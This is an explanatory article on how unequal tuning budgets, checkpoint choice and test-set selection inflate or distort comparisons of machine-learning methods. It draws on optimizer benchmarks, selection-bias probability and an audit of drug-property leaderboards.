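# How machine-learning comparisons limit tuning and checkpoint selection, and what a re-run on unseen data shows

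## What a comparison of two methods is meant to measure

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples, as a training procedure adjusts it until it does the task well. Researchers often propose new training procedures and new program designs. To show that a new one beats an old one, they usually run both on the same task and compare the scores. A benchmark is a public version of this comparison, with a shared dataset and an agreed way of scoring, so that different researchers can compare their results.

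But a score depends not only on the method but also on how many settings people tried and how many scores they looked at before choosing one to publish. Organisers of benchmarks and competitions have written rules to limit both.

### A new optimizer against AdamW

Suppose a researcher has invented a new optimizer, a procedure that changes a neural network's internal numbers (its weights) step by step so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the training examples. The researcher wants to show that it works better than AdamW, the optimizer most people use by default. AdamW is the *baseline*, the established method that the new one has to beat. The network's task is to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images, into ten categories such as frogs, trucks and ships.

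The researcher divides the photographs into three sets. The optimizer adjusts the network on the 45,000 in the training set. The network never learns from the 5,000 in the validation set, but the researcher uses them to choose between versions of it. The last 10,000 are the test set, meant for the final score. A network that names 9,500 of them correctly scores 95%.

There are versions to choose between partly because optimizers have hyperparameters, settings that someone has to pick because training does not learn them. Examples are the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, and weight decay, which is how strongly the optimizer pulls the weights towards zero. A trial is one training run with one configuration of these settings, and a sweep is a set of trials run to find the best configuration. The researcher also has to decide which values a sweep may try (the search space)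 and how many trials to run, say 20 (the tuning budget, which people also measure in hours or computation).

Randomness in training adds more versions. Each trial starts from random weights and goes through the photographs in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Two trials with identical hyperparameters and different seeds get different scores. The researcher also saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training set. With 200 passes and 20 trials, that makes 4,000 saved networks per optimizer, and the published score could come from any of them. The choice of checkpoint can change which optimizer scores higher. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that two optimizers can swap ranks late in training, when the learning rate falls.

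The textbook procedure is to pick the network with the best validation score and measure it once on the test set. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, points out that the field never really worked this way. Statisticians advised keeping test sets hidden, but practitioners put them on the internet. Anyone can download CIFAR-10's test photographs and labels for free, which makes them a visible test split, meaning test data whose labels or scores people can see while they are still making choices.

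### Unequal effort and test-set selection

The new optimizer can win without being better if the researcher runs 200 trials with it but trains AdamW only once, with settings copied from an old paper. Suppose nobody uses the test photographs until the end. Both test scores are then valid measurements of the two networks, but comparing them doesn't show which optimizer is better, because only the new one was tuned. This fault is called *unequal effort*.

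A comparison can mislead even when both methods get the same number of trials. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant of Muon, an optimizer that several developers now use for large language models. The variant weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same learning rate and weight decay, taken from a published rule, the variant won by 0.035 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). That is equivalent to about 1.5 times the computation. Neither score was the best of several, so the gap did not come from picking a lucky run. When Xin tuned the two versions separately, the gap fell to 0.0026, a saving of about 3%. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both versions, especially the ordinary one, which did best when learning rate times weight decay was about a fifth of the shared value. The remaining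 gap does look real, because the variant won on all four seeds and its lead grew with the size of the model, although the larger sizes had only one seed each.

Wen and colleagues found the same thing at a larger scale. Papers on new optimizers for language models commonly claim to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of them copied their AdamW settings from one old recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, none of the ten alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Copying AdamW's settings can also hurt the new optimizer. Lion, one of the ten, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

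The other fault, *test-set selection*, can occur even when both optimizers get equal tuning effort. The researcher gives each one 20 trials from equally sensible search spaces, but then publishes the highest test accuracy among the trials instead of choosing by validation score. The winning trial scored highest partly through luck on those particular 10,000 photographs, so the published accuracy is too high by an amount called the selection inflation.

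In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing a configuration by its test score. For each network design, they trained 30 random configurations and picked a winner from the same pool twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The tuning effort was identical, but on CIFAR-10 the winner picked by test score scored 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher on the test set. Researchers also select on the data they report in ordinary work. The organisers of ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, keep the official test labels private, so researchers report scores on its validation split. The official example code for PyTorch, a standard software library, checks that same split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint.

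Selecting on the test set mainly inflates scores when researchers do it for every method, but it can also change the ranking when they do it for only some. Fregonara and colleagues compared eight network designs on each of five datasets. When they selected on the test set for one design but not its rivals, that design could overtake a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. When they did so for every design, this happened in 2 cases. They used random search, in which no trial learns from earlier ones, and they say a smarter search could inflate scores more.

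Older papers combine tuning on test-set feedback with uneven comparisons between methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found both faults in research on training networks to judge how similar two images are. When it tuned every method with the same automated procedure, without using test data, most of the differences between methods shrank considerably.

### Two networks, or two methods

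Suppose a researcher has run fair tuning sweeps for both optimizers. The network trained with the new optimizer scores 95.4% and the one trained with AdamW scores 94.8%. By a significance test, a gap this size is unlikely to come from the choice of test photographs. The researcher has learned that the first network is probably better than the second. But the question was about the optimizers, and each would have produced a different network with another seed.

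Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish a "model", one particular set of trained weights, from a "learning approach", the whole recipe that produced it. To compare an approach with itself, they trained 100,000 networks on each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in text, changing only the random seed, and split them at random into two groups. A sound test at the usual 5% threshold should report a difference between networks from the two groups about 5% of the time. Tests comparing single runs reported a difference in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task.

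When the best of 50 networks from each group was picked on validation data before the comparison, the false-alarm rate still ranged from 9% to 29%. The significance test accounted for luck in the test examples, as intended, but it cannot account for luck in training because it compares only one network from each group.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, conclude that strong evidence that one method is better than another ideally needs many trials that vary the data sample, the starting weights and the hyperparameter choices. Hyperparameter choices belong on that list because tuning is part of what produced the network.

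### A method includes its tuning

To run AdamW, someone must first choose its settings, such as a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) designed AlgoPerf, a competition for methods that train networks quickly. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, they describe most training algorithms as templates that someone still has to fill in.

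Could the inventor fill in the template once, for everybody? They checked. They took four optimizers, 100 hyperparameter settings for each, and eight workloads (a workload is one training task: a dataset, a model, a metric and a target). Write val(w, h) for the validation error on workload w with setting h, and best(w) for the lowest error that any of the 100 settings reached there. The cost of using one setting everywhere is then

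Φ = min over h of [ max over w of |val(w, h) − best(w)| / best(w) ].

In words: for each setting, find the workload where it does worst relative to the best available, then take the setting whose worst case is mildest. For AdamW, Φ came to 0.195. So even the best all-round setting was 19.5% worse than it needed to be on some workload, which would turn an error rate of 20% into about 24%. The lowest figure among the four optimizers was 0.169. (They ran each setting once, so part of this is luck in the winning run, but probably not most of it.)

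Methods have to be tuned before they are compared, and how they are tuned affects the result. Dahl and colleagues tuned the optimizer AdamW with two reasonable-looking search spaces, a broad one and a narrow one contained entirely within it. Given unlimited trials, the broad space would do at least as well, but with 20 trials the narrow space did better on all eight workloads. For a standard network on ImageNet, the typical error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. An improvement of one percentage point would be a respectable result for a new optimizer, but here only the search space changed.

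The aim of the tuning also matters. In another experiment, AdamW reached a median error of 22.7% when trained for 187,000 steps and 22.6% when trained for 233,000. Someone seeking the lowest possible error would choose the longer run. Someone whose rival method matched that error in fewer steps could then claim a speed-up over AdamW, even though AdamW itself could have reached nearly the same error in fewer steps.

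Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning procedure, including the search space, must be treated as part of the algorithm, so AdamW with two different tuning procedures is in effect two methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reaches the same view while studying a different problem, training on data from some sources and testing on data from another. It argues that an algorithm with no strategy for choosing its hyperparameters "remains incomplete", and that its designers are responsible for supplying one.

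### Why baselines come out weak

Researchers who propose an optimizer also run the baselines, and Dahl and colleagues describe how easily they can make mistakes in good faith. They might pick a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method and never find out whether it suits AdamW. Or, on a task where networks tend to memorise their training data, they might give the baseline too little regularisation for how fast it learns. Careless experiments also need the fewest resources and tend to produce the most impressive results.

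Their own CIFAR-10 experiment shows how a small oversight in tuning can reverse a comparison. They trained a common image network with AdamW and with Nesterov, an older optimizer, and Nesterov had the lower test error, 3.76% against 4.07%. They then changed one detail of the network's last block, which made training unstable at high learning rates. Nesterov's error jumped to 7.26%, while AdamW's rose only to 4.20%. The known remedy is warm-up, which means starting with a small learning rate and raising it over the first thousand steps. With warm-up, Nesterov's error fell to 3.78%, again lower than AdamW's. A researcher who swept the learning rate carefully but didn't think of warm-up would have reported that AdamW was far better.

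Experienced users of a method know about settings that outsiders often miss. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), which is about recommender systems, suggests that search spaces are often incomplete and are no substitute for experience with a method. Some settings that matter are never searched because the people who know the method find them too obvious to write down. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) names nine things that need attention before AdamW is a strong baseline for a language model, including the warm-up length, the batch size and which parameters to exempt from weight decay.

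Re-tuning every method and comparing the results with the published scores can reveal bias from uneven tuning. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) did this for image classification with few training images. After re-tuning, the standard baseline beat its published scores by wide margins, while the specialised methods landed much closer to theirs. The data splits did not match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it is enough to show that the specialised methods had been tuned more carefully than the baseline.

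Some gains remain even against a strong baseline. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no alternative beat a carefully tuned AdamW on one text task and one image task, but Muon and a related optimizer clearly beat it on a larger text task.

Counts of trials leave out some of the effort that goes into a method. If a researcher tries a thousand variants of an optimizer and publishes the one that works "without much tuning", the tuning happened during development. Dahl and colleagues think this effort is nearly impossible to measure, but they don't much mind it as long as the optimizer also works on tasks the researcher never tried.

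### The order of the work

A fair comparison of the new optimizer and AdamW goes roughly like this. An organiser, ideally someone with no stake in the result, first fixes the tuning budget, say 20 trials for each side. (AlgoPerf allows a small fixed amount of tuning, or none for entries that tune themselves.) Each side then declares its search space and anything it will hold constant before the runs that count. Before seeing any test accuracy, they also agree on a rule for which checkpoint gets scored, for instance the one with the best validation accuracy.

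After tuning, each side freezes its code and settings. The organiser runs the frozen submissions again, with or without retraining the networks, scores them on photographs that played no part in any earlier choice, and compares these scores with the original ones. If both optimizers' scores drop by about the same amount, the new photographs may simply be harder. If the new optimizer led by 0.4 points on the public test photographs but leads by only 0.1 on the unseen ones, some of the original lead probably came from selection. Whether the remaining 0.1 is meaningful depends on how much the scores vary when only the seed changes.

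## How picking the best of many scores inflates the result

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when every score is measured correctly. Basic probability theory gives the size of this inflation, which depends more on the size of the test set and how similar the networks are than on the number of trials.

### The best of K equal scores

Suppose 20 trials produce 20 equally good networks, and each would name 80% of images correctly if the test set were endless. The real test set has 1,000 images. On n images, the score of a network with true accuracy p varies around p with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of

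σ = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

Each score is a point or so above or below the network's true performance. One network's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but if a researcher tests 20 networks and keeps the one with the best score, that score is almost certainly too high.

To see how lucky, write ε₁, …, ε_K for the errors of K scores, and treat each as a bell-shaped (normal) random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let E stand for the average over many possible test sets. Then for any positive number t,

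exp(t · E[max ε]) ≤ E[exp(t · max ε)] ≤ E[exp(t · ε₁)] + … + E[exp(t · ε_K)] = K · exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. The last is the standard formula for a normal random number. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. This is true for every t, and the t that makes the right-hand side smallest is √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives

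E[max ε] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

For K = 20 the square root is about 2.45, so the best score exceeds the true accuracy by at most 3.1 points on average. If the 20 errors are independent, the actual average is 1.87σ, or about 2.4 points. The researcher would then publish roughly 82.4% for a network whose true accuracy is 80%, a gap larger than the improvements many papers report.

### Why scores on the same test items move together

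But the 20 errors are not independent, because all 20 networks classify the same 1,000 photographs. Some photographs are blurry or odd, and nearly every network gets them wrong. If the test set happens to contain many of those, all 20 scores drop together. Luck can affect which network scores highest only when it differs between networks.

Suppose any two scores have correlation ρ. Each error splits into a part common to all the networks, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to each network, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part shifts every score equally and averages to zero over possible test sets, so only the second part inflates the best of K scores. The expected excess is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

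At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.32, which reduces the 2.4 points to about 0.75. For two networks that are both 80% accurate, this correlation means that exactly one of them is right on about 32 of the 1,000 images, compared with 320 if their mistakes were unrelated. Such a high correlation is plausible because versions of one network that differ only in learning rate or seed can easily make mostly the same mistakes.

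The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for 1,000 test items and 80% accuracy.

| Scores to choose from (K) | Ceiling, σ√(2 ln K) | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

The excess depends on K only through a logarithm, so going from 20 trials to 1,000 less than doubles it. The number of test items matters more. Using ten times as many divides every figure in the table by 3.2, the same reduction that a correlation of 0.9 gives.

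The calculation also assumes that all the configurations are equally good, which is the case that inflates the best score most. If one configuration is ten points better than the rest, it wins on any test set, and its score has no selection inflation. Real sweeps fall in between, with a few learning rates that perform badly and a cluster of good settings whose winner is decided by chance.

The best validation score in a sweep is too high for the same reason as the best test score. The textbook procedure of choosing on validation data and measuring once on a separate test set works because the luck that helped the winner on the validation set doesn't carry over, so selection doesn't inflate the test score.

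### A good selection score can pick a worse model

Using a small sample to choose a configuration can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Cawley and Talbot (2010) describe both problems for machine learning in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They define over-fitting in model selection as improving the selection score past the point where performance on new data starts to get worse.

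They used kernel ridge regression, an older kind of classifier with only a few hyperparameters. On an artificial task, they generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to lower its cross-validation error. (In cross-validation, each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set.) On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted chance patterns in the 64 examples.

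The same thing happened on real data. They compared a simple version of the classifier, which uses one width setting for all input features, with a flexible version that has a separate width for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version got a better selection score after tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). The simple version had significantly lower error on most of their 13 datasets, and the flexible version on only one.

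More hyperparameters give a search more ways to fit noise. This is a reason to limit the search space as well as the number of trials, at least when there is little data for choosing between configurations.

### When each score guides the next trial

The formula σ√(2 ln K) applies when a researcher fixes all K configurations in advance. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates that kind of search with a cartoon in which scientists test whether jelly beans cause acne, trying one colour after another until one passes the usual significance threshold by chance. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how many colours the scientists tested.

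Most people use earlier scores to choose which settings to try next. For example, they see that a learning rate of 0.002 did well and then try 0.0015. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive analysis, in which people propose new analyses after seeing earlier results, set parameters based on those results, and reuse the same datasets. The standard guarantees assume that people chose the whole procedure before looking at the data.

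A contrived example shows why adaptivity can be so much worse. A test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin flips, so nobody can expect to beat 50%. A contestant submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees the score of each. The best sheet would score about 54%. But the contestant can get a higher score by combining the sheets. They first reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, which puts it above 50%. Then they take a majority vote of the 100 sheets on each question.

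Each sheet now agrees with the answer key about 1.3 points more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages to score around 60%. With 500 sheets, the best single sheet scores about 55% and the vote about 71%. On 1,000 fresh questions, both would score about 50%.

In this example, the inflation depends on the ratio of submissions to questions. A test set of n questions therefore becomes unreliable after a number of adaptive submissions proportional to n, while it could remain reliable for a number of pre-planned submissions that grows exponentially with n. *The Generic Holdout* gives the same rates for the general case, with exponentially many queries possible without adaptivity and only linearly many with naive adaptive use.

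Dwork and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, a program that sits between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the training score with the held-out score. If they are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Because this reveals little about the held-out data, the analyst can request far more scores, up to a number that grows with the square of n.

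Ordinary adaptive tuning leaks less information about the evaluation data than a majority vote over random guesses, which nobody uses to tune an optimizer. People use adaptive tuning because it finds better configurations. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes that a large study of Kaggle, the machine-learning competition site, found little evidence of substantial over-fitting even though entrants repeatedly scored their models on the same public test data. The theory is therefore a reason to be careful with adaptive search, but it gives little indication of how much a typical search inflates the score.

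### Thirty configurations, 36,000 networks

Fregonara and colleagues measured this inflation in the non-adaptive case. For each of their 40 pairs of design and benchmark, they ran the search over 30 configurations 30 times, which meant training 36,000 networks and took about 8,000 GPU hours.

For each repeat, the researchers drew a new training set at random, with replacement, from the full pool and split the remaining examples equally into a validation set and a test set. The inflation is the difference in test score between the network picked on the test set and the network picked on the validation set. It can't be negative, because the network picked on the test set has the highest test score of all 30 by definition.

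Two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, are image-like. MNIST-1D turns handwritten digits into short signals. The other three are language tasks, for which the eight designs were language models already trained on large amounts of text. In RTE the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The table compares the average inflation over the eight designs with the theory. The σ column is calculated from each benchmark's average accuracy and test-set size.

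| Benchmark | Test items | σ of one score (points) | Ceiling for K = 30 (points) | Measured inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.80 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.28 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 1.13 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Test-set tuning inflated the average score for each of the 40 pairs, by 0.08 points (two designs on CIFAR-10) to 2.81 points (DistilBERT, a small language model, on RTE). As the formula predicts, inflation was largest on benchmarks with few test items. But the measured inflation was only a fifth to a little over a third of the ceiling, in line with the fifth that *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measured for an automated tuning tool.

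Correlated errors probably account for much of that shortfall, and real differences between configurations account for another part. On CIFAR-10 the two rules gave the same test score in 48% of repeats, nearly always because they had picked the same network. On MRPC, where the test set is much smaller, they did so in only 13%.

The effect doesn't take many trials to appear. On four of the benchmarks, a search over three configurations was enough for the winner picked on test scores to reliably beat the one picked on validation scores, while CIFAR-10 needed about 15. Lucky seeds explain only part of the inflation. The seed was one of the settings the search varied, and it accounted for 16% to 28% of the hyperparameters' contribution.

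For CIFAR-10, they also checked whether the gain was real using CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer photographs collected to resemble the originals. On this set, the networks picked by validation score averaged 86.16% and the ones picked by test score averaged 86.12%. The 0.12-point advantage from picking by test score had disappeared, as expected if it was only luck.

### What happened to the rankings

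An inflated score matters less if all the scores rise together. Of the 18 cases in which a design tuned on the test set overtook a rival tuned on validation data, five were on RTE, five on MRPC, four on CoLA, three on MNIST-1D and one on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 case, ResNet-44 scored 93.61% with validation tuning and VGG-15, an older design, scored 93.58%. Tuned on the test set, VGG-15 scored 93.71%, so anyone comparing that score with ResNet-44's validation-tuned one would report the wrong winner.

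When every design used the test set, only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. The designs in these pairs were 0.30 and 0.14 points apart respectively, while the scores varied by 1.34 and 0.88 points from one repeat to the next, so their order was a matter of chance anyway. The top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

Results for single repeats are similar. The eight designs form 28 pairs. Tuning everything on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of those pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Tuning without the test set and then repeating the procedure on another random split reversed 2.5 to 7.2 pairs, at least twice as many.

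Fregonara and colleagues therefore take a more relaxed view than the textbooks. They argue that published scores from test-set tuning still have value, as long as people compare them with each other. A researcher who follows the textbooks and doesn't tune on the test set must compare their score with published scores that were tuned on it, so their work looks worse than it deserves. If researchers disclosed test-set tuning, others could follow the same procedure and compare like with like. Fregonara and colleagues state explicitly that they don't want to normalise the practice.

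They also point out that the inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 cases. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because averaging over repeated runs removes run-to-run variation, which raises scores as often as it lowers them, but not selection inflation, which only raises them. A bias of half a standard deviation is hard to see in one run, but over 30 runs it amounts to almost three standard errors, enough to pass a significance test.

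The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They used random search because that was the setting where they had evidence of test-set tuning in published work. The tasks are small, and none involves regression (predicting a quantity), where they cite earlier work suggesting that over-fitting may be worse. Thirty repeats per pair is the minimum they considered acceptable. They reran one design with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, and the inflation stayed small compared with the noise. This rerun had a bigger budget but still used random search.

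### A shared bias need not be an equal one

The bigger worry is that the inflation may differ between methods. In Fregonara and colleagues' results, it was roughly but not exactly the same. On RTE, the weakest design gained 2.81 points from test-set tuning and the strongest gained 1.26. The strongest was so far ahead that this didn't affect the result, but a gap of 1.5 points would decide a comparison between two closely matched methods.

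Cawley and Talbot found a case in which applying the same biased procedure to every method favoured one of them. Their 13 datasets each came with a fixed list of training and test splits, 100 for most datasets. Careful researchers would tune afresh on every split, but many published papers tuned on only the first five, took the median of the chosen settings, and used those settings on every split. Because the splits overlap, examples that had helped to choose the settings reappeared in later test sets.

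With honest tuning, the three classifiers were almost level, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 across the 13 datasets. With the shortcut, kernel ridge regression moved ahead, with an average rank of 1.54 against 2.23 for both of the others. That lead was not statistically significant overall, but the bias differed between methods. On the heart-disease data, the shortcut cut kernel ridge regression's error by 1.01 points and a rival's by 0.27. The difference in bias between these two methods was significant on five of the 13 datasets, always in kernel ridge regression's favour.

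They then made the tuning of kernel ridge regression noisier by scoring configurations on fewer random validation splits. Under unbiased evaluation, the method performed poorly with five splits or fewer. The shortcut hid this almost completely, so it inflated the results most when the tuning was least reliable.

The shortcut differs from tuning on the test set, and part of its bias came from the median, which smooths out bad choices even when no test data leaks. The datasets are also tiny by modern standards. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment is closer to current practice with neural networks, so it deserves more weight in judging how large the problem usually is. But it compared designs with the same number of trials and, within each benchmark, the same search space. Cawley and Talbot's result is a reason not to assume the same outcome when one method has ten hyperparameters and the other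 has two.

### One test-tuned model on the drug leaderboards

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, show how one-sided tuning can affect a public ranking. They studied 22 leaderboards on the Therapeutics Data Commons platform for predicting ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity), the properties that determine whether a promising molecule can work as a drug. Each leaderboard has its own dataset, a fifth of which is the test set, and anyone can download the test answers.

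The team, which includes researchers at the company Receptor.AI, built its own model from decision trees and a numerical description of each molecule. It tuned the model in two stages. One added groups of input features one at a time and kept those that helped, and the other searched for good hyperparameters. In the proper version, the team guided both stages by cross-validation on the training data. It then repeated both stages, guided by the test data instead.

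The model tuned without the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. The version tuned on the test set reached the top three on 10 and came first on five. Tuning on the test set improved the model's rank on 15 leaderboards, left it unchanged on six and lowered it on one. For predicting liver injury, the model rose from 16th place to 2nd, and its score went from 0.86 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For predicting the rate at which liver enzymes clear a drug, it rose from 14th to 1st.

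These jumps are far bigger than the inflation on CIFAR-10, probably for two reasons. First, the test sets are small. In *Noisy evaluation and comparison in the ADMET group leaderboard*, leaderboard user feiyang-cai (2024) put the usual dataset size at under 1,000 molecules, which leaves fewer than 200 for testing. Second, the search chose the inputs as well as the hyperparameters, and it was adaptive, since each feature group it added depended on the scores of the earlier ones. Koleiev and colleagues didn't separate these causes, so how much each contributed is unknown.

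Real entries had the same fault, and at least some cases look accidental. Two models by one author used a function call that reshuffled the whole dataset before tuning, which put some test molecules in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the call, one model fell from 1st place to 3rd on its leaderboard and the other from 2nd to 8th. Feiyang-cai had already told the maintainers in November 2024 that several methods tuned their hyperparameters on the test data. A maintainer replied that the team would look into it and could send a warning.

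Some of the ranking reflects real differences between models. MapLight was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards. Tuning on the test set lifted a middling model to the top of some leaderboards, but that model reached the top three on far fewer. MapLight also uses the same input features for every task, so they can't have been picked to suit each test set. When Koleiev and colleagues re-ran MapLight, its scores on most tasks barely changed.

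### Why the rule has to bind everyone

The ADMET experiment compared one model tuned on the test data with rivals that, as far as anyone knows, had mostly not been tuned on it. Such one-sided tuning also changed the ranking in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has tested what happens on the ADMET leaderboards when every entrant tunes on the test data. The ranking might well stay the same, although the small test sets and adaptive searches make that less certain than it was for CIFAR-10.

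The worst rule an organiser can set is a ban on test-set tuning that only scrupulous entrants obey, because the ranking then mixes tuned and untuned scores and puts the entrants who obeyed at the bottom. A ban the organiser can enforce is better than open permission, because it gives uninflated scores as well as a fair order. If the organiser can't enforce a ban, allowing test-set tuning and labelling every score is at least fairer than letting some entrants tune in secret.

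A fair comparison also has to give each side the same number of scores to choose from. Suppose both optimizers may choose by test accuracy, but the new one gets 1,000 trials and AdamW gets 20. With 1,000 test images and errors correlated at 0.9, the expected inflation is 1.3 points for the new optimizer and 0.75 for AdamW. The new optimizer would win by about half a point on average even if the two were identical. Using adaptive search for one and random search for the other could also create a gap, though no simple formula gives its size.

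Baselines copied from old papers are the hardest case, because the researcher often can't tell how the published number was chosen. The safest course is to retune the baseline under the same rule as the new method, with the same selection data and the same number of trials.

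## Setting and enforcing a tuning budget

An organiser who wants two methods to get equal tuning has to choose a unit to count, set a limit, and make sure neither method exceeds it, which is easy to get wrong.

### What a budget can count

The simplest unit for a tuning budget is the trial, because trials are easy to count and the count doesn't depend on the machine. But a limit on trials counts a one-hour run and a one-day run the same, so it favours methods that do more work per run. An entrant could also test several learning rates inside one long run and use up only one trial. An organiser who limits trials therefore has to limit the length of each trial too.

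Wall-clock time is closer to what users care about, because they have to wait for the result. But it depends on the machine and the software as well as the method, and it favours methods with fast code. The AlgoPerf competition, for example, accepts entries written in either of two rival libraries, PyTorch and JAX. On one speech workload the PyTorch version took half as long as the JAX version, because PyTorch had a faster built-in routine for that type of network. Gaps between the two libraries could reach 60% without careful engineering, but the organisers reduced most of them to 12% or less (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Neural Network Training*).

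A tuning budget can measure computation in processor-hours or training steps. Processor-hours count five trials on five machines the same as five trials in a row on one machine, whereas a wall-clock limit favours whoever has more machines. Counting steps ignores how long each one takes, which favours methods with slow, elaborate steps. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, the report on AlgoPerf's newest round, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 entries by time and then by steps to check how much this matters. A JAX version of Muon, which does a lot of arithmetic per step, scored 0.28 by time and 0.31 by steps on AlgoPerf's scale of 0 to 1, but no entry moved by more than one place. The check probably understates the difference because every run still stopped at a time limit, so a slow method that would have reached its target a little later got no credit under either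 measure.

### Why the size of the budget can decide the winner

Suppose a random trial finds a good setting with probability p. Then K independent trials find at least one good setting with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a random trial finds a good setting 20% of the time for method A and 60% of the time for method B, and that A's good settings train faster than B's. Then A wins whenever tuning finds a good setting for it, and B wins only when tuning finds a good setting for B and not for A.

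| Trials for each method | A finds a good setting, and wins | B finds a good setting | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 49% | 94% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 1% |

With one trial each, B wins more than twice as often as A. With five trials, A wins twice as often as B, although A still fails to find a good setting a third of the time. With 20 trials, A almost always wins. Only the number of trials changes between rows, so B is the better choice for someone who can run one trial, and A is better for someone who can run 20.

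In 2019 Choi, Shallue and colleagues showed in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that changing the hyperparameter search space could reverse published rankings of optimizers. In 2020 Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues argued in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that a fair comparison has to include the tuning needed to find good settings. They found that Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, was the most practical choice, particularly when the tuning budget was small.

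For the 2026 AlgoPerf report, Kasimbeg and colleagues drew 100 configurations for each of four optimizers and ran every configuration on nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the workload's time limit by the time the run took to reach its target, so a run that reached the target in half the limit scored 2. If a run stopped short, they extended its curve to estimate when it would have reached the target, and gave it zero if that was more than twice the limit. They averaged each configuration's scores over the nine workloads and counted an average of 0.20 or less as a failure.

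The four optimizers are NadamW, Muon, AdEMAMix and DiLoCo. NadamW is a close relative of AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of past gradients to AdamW. DiLoCo runs AdamW in an inner loop and periodically corrects the result in an outer loop.

| Optimizer | Configurations that failed | Best single configuration for all workloads | Best configuration for each workload | Share kept with a single configuration |
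|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61% |
| NadamW | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 | 66% |
| Muon | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47% |
| AdEMAMix | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 | 42% |

With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score. In a random draw of five NadamW configurations, all five fail about one time in six, while DiLoCo almost never fails. With more trials, NadamW and Muon overtook DiLoCo because their best configurations are better than its best.

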